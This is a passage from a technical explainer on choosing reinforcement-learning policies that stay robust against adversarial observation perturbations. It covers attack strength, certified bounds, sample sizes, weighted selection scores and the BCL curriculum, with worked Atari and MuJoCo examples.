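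Large images also make an attack harder to learn, because an attacker for Atari would have to choose 28,224 changes at every step. PA-AD, an attack that Sun, Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, learns only how the agent's action should shift, then uses gradient steps to search for an image change that produces that shift. This makes the learning problem much smaller, but the attack again depends on gradients, so PA-AD should supplement attacks that use random starts.

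### Certificates bound the reward from below

An attack gives an upper bound on a policy's worst-case reward, apart from sampling error, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Together, these bounds can show which of two policies has the better worst case, provided they apply to the same limits on the attacker. If policy A has a certificate of 800 points and some attack reduces policy B to 600, A has the better worst case regardless of what attacks anyone invents later. If A's certificate is only 300, these figures don't show which policy is better in the worst case.

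Oikarinen and colleagues proposed the greedy worst-case reward, a measure that takes little compute. At every step, it uses bounds on the network's outputs to list the actions that some alteration within ε might cause. It then makes the agent take the listed action with the lowest Q-value, and adds up the reward over the episode. The list includes every action an attacker could cause, but the total is not a strict lower bound, because the action with the lowest estimated value now may not lead to the worst episode.

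The bounds come from interval bound propagation, which passes a range for each quantity through the network instead of a single number. These ranges ignore how quantities vary together. If a network subtracts a quantity between 0 and 1 from itself, the answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess width can build up over the layers, and Wu and Vorobeychik note that the bounds are meaningful only for small ε. At larger ε, almost every action may appear possible for every policy. The measure then gives the reward of an agent that always takes the action it rates lowest, which is little help in judging which policy is more robust. The measure also favours policies that learned to keep these particular bounds tight, such as those trained with RADIAL.

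Other certificates apply to a smoothed policy, which adds random Gaussian noise to each observation before choosing an action. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* describes the methods in CROP, a framework that Wu, Li and colleagues published in 2022. For a single observation, CROP averages each action's Q-value over the noise and uses the gap between the two highest averages to calculate how large an alteration must be before it could change the chosen action. For the total reward, one CROP method derives a statistical lower bound from many sampled noisy episodes. Another searches through the action changes an attacker could cause and gives a tighter bound that does not depend on sampling.

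The September 2026 paper itself develops a statistical bound for smoothed policies. It rests on the fact that noise makes the original and altered observations hard to tell apart. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the length of the alteration (the square root of the sum of its squared changes), the probability of any event can change by at most

v = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A simple bound on the reward follows:

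attacked reward ≥ smoothed policy's unattacked reward − v · (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward)

The paper gets a tighter bound by solving an optimisation problem, but the simple version shows when such bounds become too loose. The value of v rises from 0.38 when d equals σ to 0.95 when d equals 4σ. At 4σ, the simple bound is close to the lowest possible reward for nearly any policy.

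Attacks on Atari images are far beyond this range. Changing all 28,224 inputs by 10/255 gives an alteration of length 6.6. To keep v at 0.38, the noise would need a standard deviation of 6.6 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure the picture. The paper also limits the attacker to one budget for the whole episode, and its derivation assumes that the alteration comes at the initial state, whereas the Atari attacks may use the full ε on every image.

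The bounds are more useful for tasks with only a few inputs. In the paper's experiments on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using readings such as position and velocity, policies trained with moderate risk aversion generally had higher certified rewards than those trained to maximise average reward, but too much risk aversion lowered the certified reward again. These guarantees cover only the smoothed policy, so the original network has no guarantee if it is deployed without the noise.

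Certificates based on sampled episodes must also allow for sampling error. The paper subtracts a margin of K · √(ln(2/α)/(2M)), where M is the number of episodes, K is the range of the quantity it averages and α = 0.01 is the permitted chance of error. The margin is 36% of the range for 20 episodes, 5% for 1,000 and 1.6% for 10,000. Two policies with similar certificates may therefore need thousands of episodes each before their ranking is reliable.

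### How many episodes a comparison needs

Ordinary averages need fewer episodes than certificates, but 20 are often too few. The standard error of an average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between episodes and n is the number of episodes. For the difference between two independent averages, it is

√(s_A²/n + s_B²/n)

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each candidate needs about

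n = 7.84 · (s_A² + s_B²)/d²

episodes. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level with the 80% chance of detection. The next table applies the formula to pairs of policies from Wu and Vorobeychik, taking the observed difference as the true one. In RoadRunner, it compares the top and middle policies from the earlier table.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error with 20 episodes each | Episodes needed for each policy |
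|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, nominal: 45,320 and 42,490 | 2,830 | 1,839 | 67 |
| RoadRunner, 15/255: 25,325 and 4,505 | 20,820 | 1,247 | Fewer than 20 |
| BankHeist, 15/255: 720.0 and 586.5 | 133.5 | 106 | 100 |
| BankHeist, 10/255: 1,003.5 and 988.5 | 15 | 20 | 269 |

Twenty episodes are plenty to show which RoadRunner policy does better under the four attacks, but not enough to show which has the higher nominal reward. In the last row, the difference is less than 2% of the reward, and few developers would run 269 episodes under a slow attack to resolve it. They can treat the two policies as tied and choose between them on other grounds.

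In some tasks, reward varies much more from episode to episode. For Jumper, Wu and Vorobeychik averaged over 1,000 episodes and still had standard errors of up to 0.16. With 20 episodes, the standard errors would have been up to about 1.1. The RADIAL policy led the ordinary one by 2.0 points at 10/255, but with 20 episodes that lead would have been only about 1.3 standard errors of the difference, too little to establish which policy was better.

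A standard error of zero can also mislead when a policy must almost never fail. Many Pong policies score 21.0 in all 20 games, but a policy that loses at least one point in 14% of its games would still produce 20 perfect games about 5% of the time, if the games are independent.

Taking the lowest of several noisy averages makes a policy's attacked reward look slightly worse than it is. If four attacks are equally strong and the tests are independent, the lowest average will typically be about one standard error too low. A policy that is clearly most vulnerable to one attack has hardly any such bias, so a close comparison can slightly favor that policy. Running the strongest attack again on fresh episodes removes the bias. Fresh episodes also help correct the winning policy's inflated score, which matters most when reporting the final choice.

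### Cheap attacks first, the full suite for the leaders

Wu and Vorobeychik's attacks require very different amounts of computation. For each observation, random-start FGSM requires one gradient calculation, PGD 30, the first-change attack up to 1,000 and the worst-action attack 1,000. The complete suite can take up to 2,031 gradient calculations per observation, about 66 times as many as PGD and random-start FGSM together. Graphics processors can run many of these calculations in parallel, but the amount of computation still matters when a method produces many candidates. For example, BCL without skipping trained 66 networks in each Pong run.

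Developers can save most of this work by running the two low-compute attacks on every candidate and the full suite only on the leaders. The lower of a candidate's results under those two attacks is an upper limit on its result under the full suite, apart from sampling error. Developers can run the full suite on candidates in order, starting with the highest limit, and stop when the best full result exceeds the limit of every remaining candidate. The same rule works for any selection score that rises with attacked reward.

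Among the 28 BankHeist policies in the published tables, the three with the highest limits at 15/255 are:

| BankHeist policy | Lower of PGD and random-start FGSM | Lowest of all four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BCL with RADIAL loss, then attacked observations | 961.5 | 961.5 |
| BCL with RADIAL loss, run 1 | 931.0 | 228.5 |
| BCL with attacked observations, no skipping of phases, run 2 | 720.0 | 720.0 |

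The leader scores 961.5 under the full suite. The second policy's limit is slightly lower, but with a standard error of 45 the gap could be due to chance, so that policy needs the full suite too, where it scores 228.5. The third policy's limit is far below 961.5, so testing can stop there. Running two full evaluations instead of 28 reduces the gradient calculations per observation by more than 90%.

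Keeping a fixed number of candidates based on one low-compute attack is risky. If developers had ranked the same 28 policies by random-start FGSM and kept the top three, they would have dropped the best one, which comes fourth under that attack with 1,190.5. The top three score 1,255.5, 1,234.0 and 1,201.5 under that attack, but 586.5, 470.5 and 720.0 under the full suite. The developers would have chosen the policy with 720.0 without learning that a discarded one kept 961.5.

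## Combining the two rewards in a selection score

After a developer has measured the candidates and dropped every dominated one, switching to a policy with more of one reward means accepting less of the other. The developer therefore needs a rule for how much nominal reward to give up for a given gain in reward under attack. The most common rule is a weighted average of the two rewards, and the weight has a practical meaning that helps the developer set it.

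### The weighted score as an expected reward

Suppose an agent will run for many episodes after deployment. In a share w of them nobody interferes, and the agent earns R_nom on average. In the remaining share, 1 − w, an attacker is present. The attacker uses size ε₁ in a share p₁ of these episodes, size ε₂ in a share p₂, and so on, with the p's adding up to 1. The average reward over all episodes is then

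J = w · R_nom + (1 − w) · [p₁ · R_adv(ε₁) + p₂ · R_adv(ε₂) + …]

The weight on nominal reward is therefore the share of episodes that the developer expects to pass without an attack. In the example of continued training, the earlier BankHeist policy has a nominal reward of 1,225.5 and the later one 1,215.0. If attacks are equally likely to have size 10/255 or 15/255, the policies' average rewards under attack are 726 and 986. With one episode in ten under attack, J is 1,175.6 for the earlier policy and 1,192.1 for the later one. The later policy has the higher J whenever attackers interfere in more than about 4% of episodes.

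The weight also sets a price. Switching from one candidate to another raises J if

gain in attacked reward > w/(1 − w) · loss in nominal reward

With w = 0.5, a point of nominal reward counts as much as a point of attacked reward. With w = 0.9, switching to a candidate with lower nominal reward raises J only if it gains more than nine points of attacked reward for every nominal point lost. If all the weights are positive, a dominated candidate cannot have the highest J.

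The derivation assumes that attacks are equally frequent whichever policy the developer deploys. Real attackers may return more often to a policy that is easy to beat, in which case a fixed w makes J too high for fragile policies. The derivation also assumes that an attacker who interferes does so throughout the episode, as in the published tests. Tests can miss the most harmful alterations, and any resulting overestimate of attacked reward raises J by 1 − w times that overestimate.

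### The two scores in BCL

Wu and Vorobeychik use one score between phases and another for the finished policies. After a phase that trains against size ε_i, they rank the repeats by

R_nom + ½ · [R_adv(ε_i) + R_adv(ε_{i−1})]

where ε_{i−1} is the next smaller size in the curriculum. To find the median and the best of three complete runs, they use

R_nom + ⅓ · [R_adv(ε₁) + R_adv(ε₂) + R_adv(ε₃)]

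with the three attack sizes reported for that game.

Both formulas add nominal reward to the average reward under attack. Dividing by 2 leaves every ranking unchanged and turns each formula into J with w = 0.5. Between phases, nominal reward then has a weight of one half and each attack size has a weight of one quarter. At the end, nominal reward still has one half, and each attack size has one sixth. Both scores, once halved, give the expected reward when an attacker interferes in half of all episodes. For the Procgen games, Wu and Vorobeychik add the final score on the training levels to the same score on unfamiliar levels, so nominal reward again has half the weight, split equally between the two kinds of level. They argue that nominal reward belongs in the score between phases because it is associated with stability in later training, but they don't explain why its weight should be half.

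Each reward's influence on the ranking depends on both its weight and how much the candidates differ on it, so equal weights may not give the two rewards equal influence. In Pong, almost every policy has a nominal reward of 21.0, so the final score ranks policies almost entirely by reward under attack. In RoadRunner, nominal reward can dominate the score under the same formula.

### Three RoadRunner runs, three winners

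Wu and Vorobeychik ran one version of BCL three times on RoadRunner. This version trains on attacked observations and skips attack sizes that the policy already withstands.

| Run | Nominal | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 | Mean attacked | BCL's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,225 | 36,330 | 15,670 | 300 | 17,433 | 70,658 |
| 2 | 44,275 | 40,060 | 15,785 | 1,195 | 19,013 | 63,288 |
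| 3 | 41,620 | 30,635 | 18,735 | 2,905 | 17,425 | 59,045 |

Run 1 ranks first on BCL's score, run 2 on mean attacked reward, and run 3 on reward at 15/255. Nominal reward varies by 11,605 points across the runs, while mean attacked reward varies by only 1,588, so nominal reward determines the ranking when the two are weighted equally.

Run 2 gives up 8,950 nominal points compared with run 1 and gains 1,580 points of mean attacked reward. The two tie when

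8,950 · w = 1,580 · (1 − w)

which gives w ≈ 0.15. Run 2 is therefore the better choice only if attackers interfere in more than about 85% of episodes. Run 3 trails both others on nominal reward and on mean attacked reward, so no value of w puts it first while the three attack sizes count equally.

Some of these leads may be due to chance, because each figure is based on only 20 episodes. The next table compares the leads with their standard errors, calculated from the published standard errors assuming that the measurements are independent.

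| Lead | Points | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 over run 2, nominal | 8,950 | 2,226 | 4.0 |
| Run 1 over run 2, BCL's final score | 7,370 | 2,616 | 2.8 |
| Run 2 over run 1, mean attacked | 1,580 | 1,374 | 1.1 |
| Run 3 over run 2, 15/255 | 1,710 | 536 | 3.2 |

Run 1's lead in nominal reward and run 3's lead at 15/255 are probably real, but run 2's lead in mean attacked reward could easily be due to chance. If run 2's true advantage over run 1 in mean attacked reward were two standard errors larger than measured, the two runs would tie at w ≈ 0.33. If it had no advantage, run 1 would win at every w above 0. In both cases, run 1 is still the right choice at w = 0.5. The order of runs 2 and 3 is less certain, because run 2 leads by only 1.5 standard errors on BCL's score.

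Run 3's lead at 15/255 is statistically clear but small in practice, since its policy still loses 93% of its nominal reward. If every attack had size 15/255, choosing run 3 over run 1 would lower the reward by 11,605 points in each undisturbed episode and raise it by 2,605 in each attacked one. Run 3 would therefore have the higher average reward only if more than about 82% of episodes were attacked.

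### A candidate that no weight can select

Trying every weight can fail to find the best compromise, as the Hopper agents that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021 illustrate. They compared seven agents at ε = 0.075, taking each agent's lowest reward over six kinds of attack. Three agents are non-dominated. One is SA-PPO, trained with a penalty on changes of action. The other two come from ATLA, which trains the policy and attacker in turn, and use an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier observations. One of these two also has a penalty like SA-PPO's.

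| Hopper agent | Nominal (standard deviation) | Attacked (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 (2) | 1,076 (791) |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 (452) | 1,224 (191) |
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 3,291 (600) | 1,772 (802) |

The plain ATLA agent is second on both measures. It scores lower than SA-PPO on J whenever w is above 0.40, because its 148 extra points under attack no longer make up for the 218 nominal points it lacks. It scores lower than the ATLA agent with the penalty whenever w is below 0.74. Together these ranges cover every value from 0 to 1, so at least one other agent always scores higher. As w rises, the top-scoring agent changes directly from the ATLA agent with the penalty to SA-PPO at about w = 0.63.

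On a graph of attacked against nominal reward, the plain ATLA agent lies below the straight line joining the other two. At its nominal reward of 3,487, the line is at 1,442, which is 218 points above the agent. One of the other two agents therefore has a higher J whatever the weight, so maximising J never selects the plain ATLA agent. Xu and Mannor avoided this difficulty in their problem with uncertain rewards because every non-dominated policy there is optimal for some weight, but this isn't guaranteed when choosing among a handful of saved networks.

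Despite the dent, the weighted score may not be missing a good choice. If the developer only cares about average reward, tossing a weighted coin before each episode to choose between the two outer agents can give any combination on the line between them. One such mix would match the plain ATLA agent's nominal reward and earn more under attack. The reason to choose the plain ATLA agent is that its reward under the strongest attack varies much less between episodes, with a standard deviation of 191 compared with about 800 for the others. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each attacked reward, the plain ATLA agent leads with 1,033, ahead of 970 for the ATLA agent with the penalty and 285 for SA-PPO.

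The measurements do not even establish that the plain ATLA agent is non-dominated. With 50 episodes per figure, its lead of 148 points over SA-PPO under attack has a standard error of about 115. Its nominal lead of 196 points over the ATLA agent with the penalty is also less than two standard errors. The averages illustrate the geometry, but a developer choosing among these three agents should run more episodes before relying on them.

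On the other three robots, Zhang and colleagues' averages leave no candidate in a dent, but one is nearly impossible to select:

| Robot | Agent with the highest J, as w rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA with LSTM and penalty up to 0.63, then SA-PPO |
| Walker2d | ATLA with LSTM and penalty up to 0.20, ATLA with LSTM up to 0.35, then SA-PPO |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA with LSTM and penalty up to 0.85, then ordinary PPO |
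| Ant | ATLA with LSTM and penalty up to 0.92, ATLA with LSTM up to 0.94, then PPO with LSTM |

Such a list is often more useful than a single score. In HalfCheetah, the developer only needs to judge whether attackers will interfere in more than 15% of episodes, not estimate w precisely. The weight matters more in Walker2d, although the two ATLA agents differ by only 20 points under attack, which is far too little to rank them.

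### Floors instead of weights

A floor rule excludes candidates below a minimum nominal reward and, from the rest, selects the one with the highest reward under attack. It can select candidates that no weighting of the two rewards would. In Hopper, a floor of 3,400 excludes the ATLA agent with the penalty, and the plain ATLA agent has a higher reward under attack than SA-PPO.

Wu and Vorobeychik use floors to decide when to repeat a phase of training. With the RADIAL loss, their floors are 20 in Pong, 32 in Freeway, 1,200 in BankHeist and 35,000 in RoadRunner. These are 95%, 94%, 91% and 81% of the ordinary DQN agent's nominal reward. A developer could start with these percentages, but the results do not show that they are the best ones.

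The drawback of a floor on nominal reward is that it disqualifies a candidate for any shortfall and gives no credit for reward above it. In BankHeist, a floor of 1,200 followed by the highest reward under attack at 15/255 selects the BCL policy trained first with the RADIAL loss and then on attacked observations. Its nominal reward is 1,215.0, and its reward under attack is 961.5. Raising the floor to 1,220 disqualifies this policy, and the best remaining one scores only 720.0 under attack. The policy cleared the 1,200 floor by 15 points, with a standard error of 8.4, so a fresh set of episodes could also have changed the result. Where a floor is a real requirement, candidates should clear it by about two standard errors, or the developer should run more episodes for those close to it.

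A floor on nominal reward can also sacrifice a lot of nominal reward for a small gain under attack. All three RoadRunner runs pass a floor of 40,000, so selecting by reward at 15/255 gives run 3, which scores 11,605 points lower than run 1 on nominal reward and only 2,605 points higher under attack. A weighted score would have compared the nominal loss with the gain under attack.

The developer can also reverse the rule by setting a minimum reward under attack and choosing the policy with the highest nominal reward among those that meet it. Wu and Vorobeychik require a reward of 12,000 under attack in RoadRunner before their method may skip an attack size. All three runs meet this minimum at 10/255, so the rule selects run 1, which has the highest nominal reward, but none meets it at 15/255. Wu and Vorobeychik notice a similar problem in training, where a fixed minimum makes skipping rare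 at large attack sizes because the attainable reward falls. The minimum must therefore suit the attack size, and the developer needs a fallback in case no candidate meets it.

### Worst case alone, and the trouble with ratios

A more cautious rule compares policies only by their reward at the largest attack size. In terms of J, this sets w to 0 and gives all the weight to that size. The rule suits settings where the attacker is always present and can always use the full budget.

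The rule discards information that could decide between candidates that are nearly equal at that size. In Freeway, six policies in Wu and Vorobeychik's tables score between 20.7 and 21.6 at 20/255. The highest of them, from a RADIAL curriculum without repeated phases, scores 22.5 at 15/255, while the lowest, run 3 of BCL with the RADIAL loss, scores 29.8. Choosing by the worst case alone favors the first policy for a lead of 0.9 crossings, which is less than two standard errors, and ignores its deficit of 7.3 at the next smaller size. A sensible refinement is to treat candidates as tied when chance could explain the difference, and then compare them at the next smaller size or on nominal reward.

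Developers should not choose a policy by the fraction of reward it keeps under attack, R_adv/R_nom, or by the size of the drop, R_nom − R_adv. Both measure how sensitive a policy is, and both can rank a dominated candidate first. The ratio can do so because a low nominal reward makes it easier to keep a large fraction. In Zhang and colleagues' results for HalfCheetah, SA-PPO scores 3,632 without an attack and 3,028 under the worst one, while the ATLA agent with the penalty scores 6,157 and 4,806. The ATLA agent earns far more in both conditions, but it keeps 78% of its reward and loses 1,351 points, while SA-PPO keeps 83% and loses 604.

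### The attack sizes included can decide the winner

Even in a simple average over attack sizes, the choice of sizes determines how much weight each part of the range gets. Leaving a size out gives it zero weight, and including several similar sizes gives their part of the range more weight.

This matters because training can make a policy robust mainly at one attack size. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment on HalfCheetah in which a trained agent received further training against attacks of a fixed size. Each resulting agent was robust mainly at its training size, and the protection did not carry over well to much smaller or larger attacks. Someone who compares two such agents only at the training size of one will probably choose that one. Agents trained on randomly varying sizes were robust over a wider range.

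Wu and Vorobeychik's results for Jumper allow a numerical check. They trained three PPO policies at each of three sizes, without a curriculum. The next table shows the average rewards of the three policies at each size, on the training levels and with thirty-step PGD as the attack.

| Size used in training | Nominal | 10/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 | Mean attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 7.15 | 6.87 | 5.29 | 1.10 | 4.42 |
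| 20/255 | 6.47 | 6.16 | 5.11 | 2.03 | 4.43 |
| 40/255 | 7.24 | 4.79 | 4.30 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With all three attack sizes included, the groups are almost equal. Without 40/255, the policies trained at 10/255 score 6.08 and those trained at 40/255 score 4.55. At 40/255 alone, they score 1.10 and 3.84 respectively. The choice between these two groups therefore depends on which attack sizes the developer includes. The specialisation is imperfect, since the group trained at the middle size does slightly worse at that size than the group trained at 10/255.

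One alternative is to weight each attack size in proportion to ε, so that 40/255 counts four times as much as 10/255. The mean attacked rewards then become 3.12, 3.50 and 4.11, and the group trained at the largest size is clearly ahead. Interpreting this score as an expected reward means assuming that larger attacks are more common in deployment. Without evidence of that, the extra weight only reflects a preference for resistance to large attacks.

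The same change separates two RoadRunner policies from the earlier comparison of attacks: run 2 of BCL with the RADIAL loss, and the policy trained with the RADIAL loss and then on attacked observations. BCL's final score gives them 77,035 and 77,650, a difference well within sampling error, even though the first policy keeps its full reward up to 10/255 and then loses 90% of it at 15/255. When the weights are proportional to attack size, and the attacked average still counts as much as nominal reward, the scores are 70,233 and 74,789. An average with equal weights can therefore hide a collapse at one attack size when the results at the others are excellent.

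A policy that does best at every size removes the problem, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks* describes a way to train for this. At each step, the method considers 40 attack sizes and looks for the largest one that still leaves enough of the task achievable. A learned estimate must put the agent's future reward at or above

(1 − α) · value under the strongest attack + α · value without attack

The method then draws the attack size at random, usually at or below this limit and occasionally above it, to gather experience with the whole range of sizes. Attacks are therefore weaker where a mistake would be disastrous and stronger where the agent can recover. With α = 0.6, the agent earned more reward than those trained on fixed or uniformly random sizes at every non-zero attack size tested, and it also kept a higher nominal reward. It would therefore score higher than those agents whatever weights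 the developer chose. The main experiments cover only one robot with three training seeds, and they train and test with the same type of attack, so it is uncertain how widely the advantage holds.

In the idealised theory behind the method, the agent changes its preferred action when the worst-case gain exceeds roughly α/(1 − α) times the nominal loss. The selection score uses the same threshold, with w in place of α. However, the good result with α = 0.6 does not justify setting w to 0.6, because α = 0.6 determined the attacks that produced a good agent in that experiment, and w describes how often attackers will interfere after deployment.

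### Normalisation within and across tasks

J needs no normalisation within a single task. Converting every reward to another unit, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the ranking because the weights add up to 1. But the ranking can change if the developer rescales nominal and attacked reward separately.

A common rescaling sets the worst candidate to 0 and the best to 1 on each measure. For the three RoadRunner runs, it divides nominal differences by 11,605 and differences in mean attacked reward by 1,588. Adding the two rescaled rewards gives 1.01 for run 1, 1.23 for run 2 and 0 for run 3, so run 2 wins. Equal weights on the rescaled rewards correspond to w = 0.12 in the original units, below the 0.15 at which runs 1 and 2 tie. The rescaling has magnified a difference in attacked reward that may be entirely due to chance. It also makes the comparison depend on candidates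 that nobody would choose. Without run 3, runs 1 and 2 would each get 0 on one measure and 1 on the other, so they would tie.

Comparing training methods across several games does require a common scale. Pong rewards range over 42 points, while typical RoadRunner rewards exceed 40,000, with standard errors often above 1,000. In a plain average over the two games, chance variation in RoadRunner would drown out the difference between losing every point in Pong and winning them all. A suitable scale for each game is

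normalised reward = (R − L)/(H − L)

where L is the reward of a policy that ignores the screen and H is the nominal reward of an ordinary trained agent. Both constants must be the same for every candidate, and for nominal and attacked reward alike. The weighted score can then be averaged over games without changing the meaning of w.

The choice of L can change the normalised reward considerably. In Freeway, run 2 of BCL with the RADIAL loss earns 21.2 under attack at 20/255, and the ordinary agent earns 33.9 undisturbed. With L = 0, the attacked policy's normalised reward is 63%. If L is instead the reward for always moving forward, which the similar scores of several quite different policies suggest is about 21, the normalised reward is only about 2%. Dividing by H without subtracting L would also treat games inconsistently, since total failure would count as −1 in Pong and 0 in RoadRunner.

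### Matching the rule to the situation

If operators can estimate the frequency and size of attacks from logs or a threat assessment, the natural choice is the weighted score, with weights matching the expected shares of episodes with and without attacks. BCL's equal weighting fits a deployment where attacks occur in about half of all episodes. If attacks are expected in one episode in a hundred, w should be 0.99, which may favor a policy that would be rejected under BCL's score.

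Often the developer can give only a range for w. Because J is linear in w, a candidate that wins at both ends of the range wins throughout it. If the winner changes, the developer can calculate the most that each candidate could fall short of the best one within the range, and choose the candidate with the smallest maximum shortfall. For the Hopper agents with w between 0.4 and 0.8, this maximum is 252 points for SA-PPO, 250 for the plain ATLA agent and 192 for the ATLA agent with the penalty. The ATLA agent with the penalty is therefore the safest choice, even though SA-PPO beats it when w is above 0.63.

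A floor on nominal reward suits a requirement that robustness cannot offset, such as a minimum level of service in normal operation. Ranking policies by reward at the largest attack size, using nominal reward to break near-ties, suits cases where an attacker is always present and can choose that size. If consistency between episodes matters as much as the average, none of these rules is enough alone, and the developer should also compare the spread of rewards under attack.

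## Choosing the policy from which training continues

In a curriculum, the top-ranked policy from each phase becomes the starting point for the next, so a poor choice can harm all later training. BCL reduces this risk by training several candidates in each phase and continuing from the one with the highest score.

### BCL step by step

BCL needs a rising series of attack sizes and a starting policy that already withstands small attacks. In their main Atari experiments, Wu and Vorobeychik started from the released RADIAL policy, which withstands attacks of up to 3/255, and raised the attack size in steps of 1/255. Each phase has the same steps:

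1. Train a copy of the current policy against the attack size of this phase.
2. Measure the copy's nominal and attacked reward, and compute its selection score.
3. Repeat both steps from the same starting policy, up to K times in all.
4. Continue from the copy with the highest score.
5. Move to the next attack size or, if skipping is allowed, to a larger one.

Without skipping, every phase uses all K runs (5 in BankHeist and 3 in the other three games), and the curriculum includes every attack size. Skipping allows a phase to end after a single run if the result is good enough, and allows the next phase to omit attack sizes that the chosen policy already withstands.

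Each run lasts 4.5 million frames, during which the attack size rises gradually from the previous value to the new one. Wu and Vorobeychik then test the resulting policy over 20 episodes. Its score is its nominal reward plus its average reward under attack at the current attack size and the next smaller one.

In the code that Wu and Vorobeychik released, the developer starts each phase by passing the chosen policy's file to the training script. The test script runs 20 episodes with fixed random seeds, so all candidates face the same conditions. This makes the comparison fairer, but rerunning the test on the same machine gives no new evidence, and a policy may win because it happens to suit those episodes. Changing the seeds after each phase would keep the same chance advantage from affecting repeated choices.

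The policy at the start of a phase is not a candidate in that phase, so if all K runs damage it, BCL continues from the least damaged copy. Developers can guard against this by scoring the starting policy along with the copies, which requires one more test but no training. If the starting policy scores best, they can change the training settings and repeat the phase.

### Training on attacked observations

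The two main versions of BCL train on attacked observations. The attack should push the agent toward a harmful action, not just a different one. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9.8 and 2. Switching the agent from the best action to the next best lowers the value by only 0.2, while switching it to the worst lowers it by 8.

Wu and Vorobeychik therefore look for an alteration δ, within the attack size, that makes this sum as small as possible:

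Σ p(a | o + δ) · Q_target(o, a)

The sum runs over all actions a. The agent trains with two Q-networks, one that chooses actions and one, Q_target, that evaluates them. The probabilities p come from the first network, which receives the altered observation o + δ, while Q_target receives the true observation o. The sum is lowest when the alteration leads the agent to choose an action that is bad in the true situation.

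Random-start FGSM finds an approximate solution with one gradient calculation. The program stores the resulting alteration with its experience and reuses it whenever the network trains on that experience again. Stored alterations become outdated as the network changes, so Wu and Vorobeychik reduced the store from the 200,000 experiences used by RADIAL to 50,000 so that new alterations replace old ones sooner.

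### When the score and the thresholds disagree

The version with skipping also uses two thresholds, one for nominal reward and one for attacked reward. They are 20 and 20 in Pong, 30 and 25 in Freeway, 1,200 and 1,000 in BankHeist, and 40,000 and 12,000 in RoadRunner. If the chosen policy meets the threshold for nominal reward, Wu and Vorobeychik test it against larger attacks. The next phase starts above the largest attack size at which the policy still meets the threshold for attacked reward. In their experiments, this skipped only one or two attack sizes at a time. Lower thresholds would save more training but produce less robust policies.

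The next table shows an invented phase that trains against attacks of 10/255, with the BankHeist thresholds and three candidates for simplicity.

| Candidate (invented) | Nominal | 9/255 | 10/255 | Score | Thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,320 | 1,000 | 940 | 2,290 | Nominal only |
| B | 1,220 | 1,060 | 1,020 | 2,260 | Both |
| C | 1,170 | 1,120 | 1,100 | 2,280 | Attacked only |

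Candidate A has the highest score, but its reward under attack at 10/255 is too low. Candidate B has the lowest score but is the only one that meets both thresholds. Without skipping, BCL trains all three candidates and continues from A.

With skipping, the order of the runs can affect the outcome. Suppose a phase ends when a run meets both thresholds, and B meets them but A does not. If B comes first, the phase ends and training continues from B. If A comes first, B still ends the phase, but training continues from A, which has the higher score. Wu and Vorobeychik's pseudocode avoids this conflict by comparing a single score with a single threshold, so the run that ends a phase always has the highest score so far. Their experiments use two thresholds, and they do not explain which policy to choose in such a case.

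The choice also affects the next attack size. Suppose B scores 1,005 at 11/255 and 930 at 12/255. If training continues from B, it skips 11/255 and uses 12/255 next. If it continues from A, it uses 11/255 next, because A already falls short at 10/255.

A reasonable rule is to choose the candidate with the highest score among those that meet both thresholds, or the highest score overall if none does. Here that rule selects B. B scores 30 points below A, but the difference could be due to chance, because its standard error is about 19, given standard errors of 8 for nominal reward and 15 for each attacked reward. A's higher nominal reward may make later training more stable, which is a reason to choose A instead.

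Wu and Vorobeychik also give two versions of the skipping rule. Their pseudocode stops at the smallest attack size that the policy fails to withstand, while in their experiments they look for the largest size at which it passes. The two rules differ for a policy that fails at 11/255 and passes at 12/255. Stopping at the first failure is safer, because such a result means the test at 12/255 was too weak or the scores were noisy.

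### Results with and without repeated runs

Wu and Vorobeychik compared BCL with a curriculum that trains once at each attack size, running each method three times. The table shows the median run's reward under attack at the largest attack size, with the range over the three runs in brackets. They chose the median run by its score over all conditions, so its reward at any one attack size may not be the middle of the three.

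| Game and attack size | One run per phase | BCL without skipping | BCL with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 25/255 | −21.0 (all −21.0) | 21.0 (20.1 to 21.0) | 20.9 (20.8 to 20.9) |
| Freeway, 20/255 | 0.0 (0.0 to 3.9) | 17.4 (16.1 to 17.4) | 20.8 (17.6 to 21.5) |
| BankHeist, 15/255 | 0.0 (all 0.0) | 250.5 (248.5 to 720.0) | 586.5 (113.0 to 586.5) |
| RoadRunner, 15/255 | 0 (0 to 5) | 6,335 (4,845 to 6,445) | 1,195 (300 to 2,905) |

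In all four games, every BCL run did better than every run of the plain curriculum. In Pong, agents trained with the plain curriculum lost every point, while agents trained with BCL won nearly all of them.

The effect of skipping is much less clear, so it is easier to justify as a way to save computation than as a way to make policies more robust. Wu and Vorobeychik found that it usually improved both nominal reward and robustness, and suggested that it may keep the policy from adapting too closely to small attacks. In BankHeist, the median run scored 586.5 with skipping and 250.5 without it, but the averages over all three runs were 390 and 406. In RoadRunner, every run without skipping did better at 15/255 than every run with it.

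### What the comparison does not isolate

The BCL runs and the plain curriculum differ in more than the repeated runs. The BCL runs began with the RADIAL policy, while the plain curriculum began with an ordinary policy with no adversarial training. In Pong, Freeway and BankHeist, the weight on the ordinary loss stayed at 0.8 in the BCL runs but fell from 1 to 0.5 during each run of the plain curriculum.

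The robust starting policy alone cannot explain the results, since it loses every point in Pong at 10/255, but it may have made later training easier. A plain curriculum that started from the same RADIAL policy might have done much better than the one in the table.

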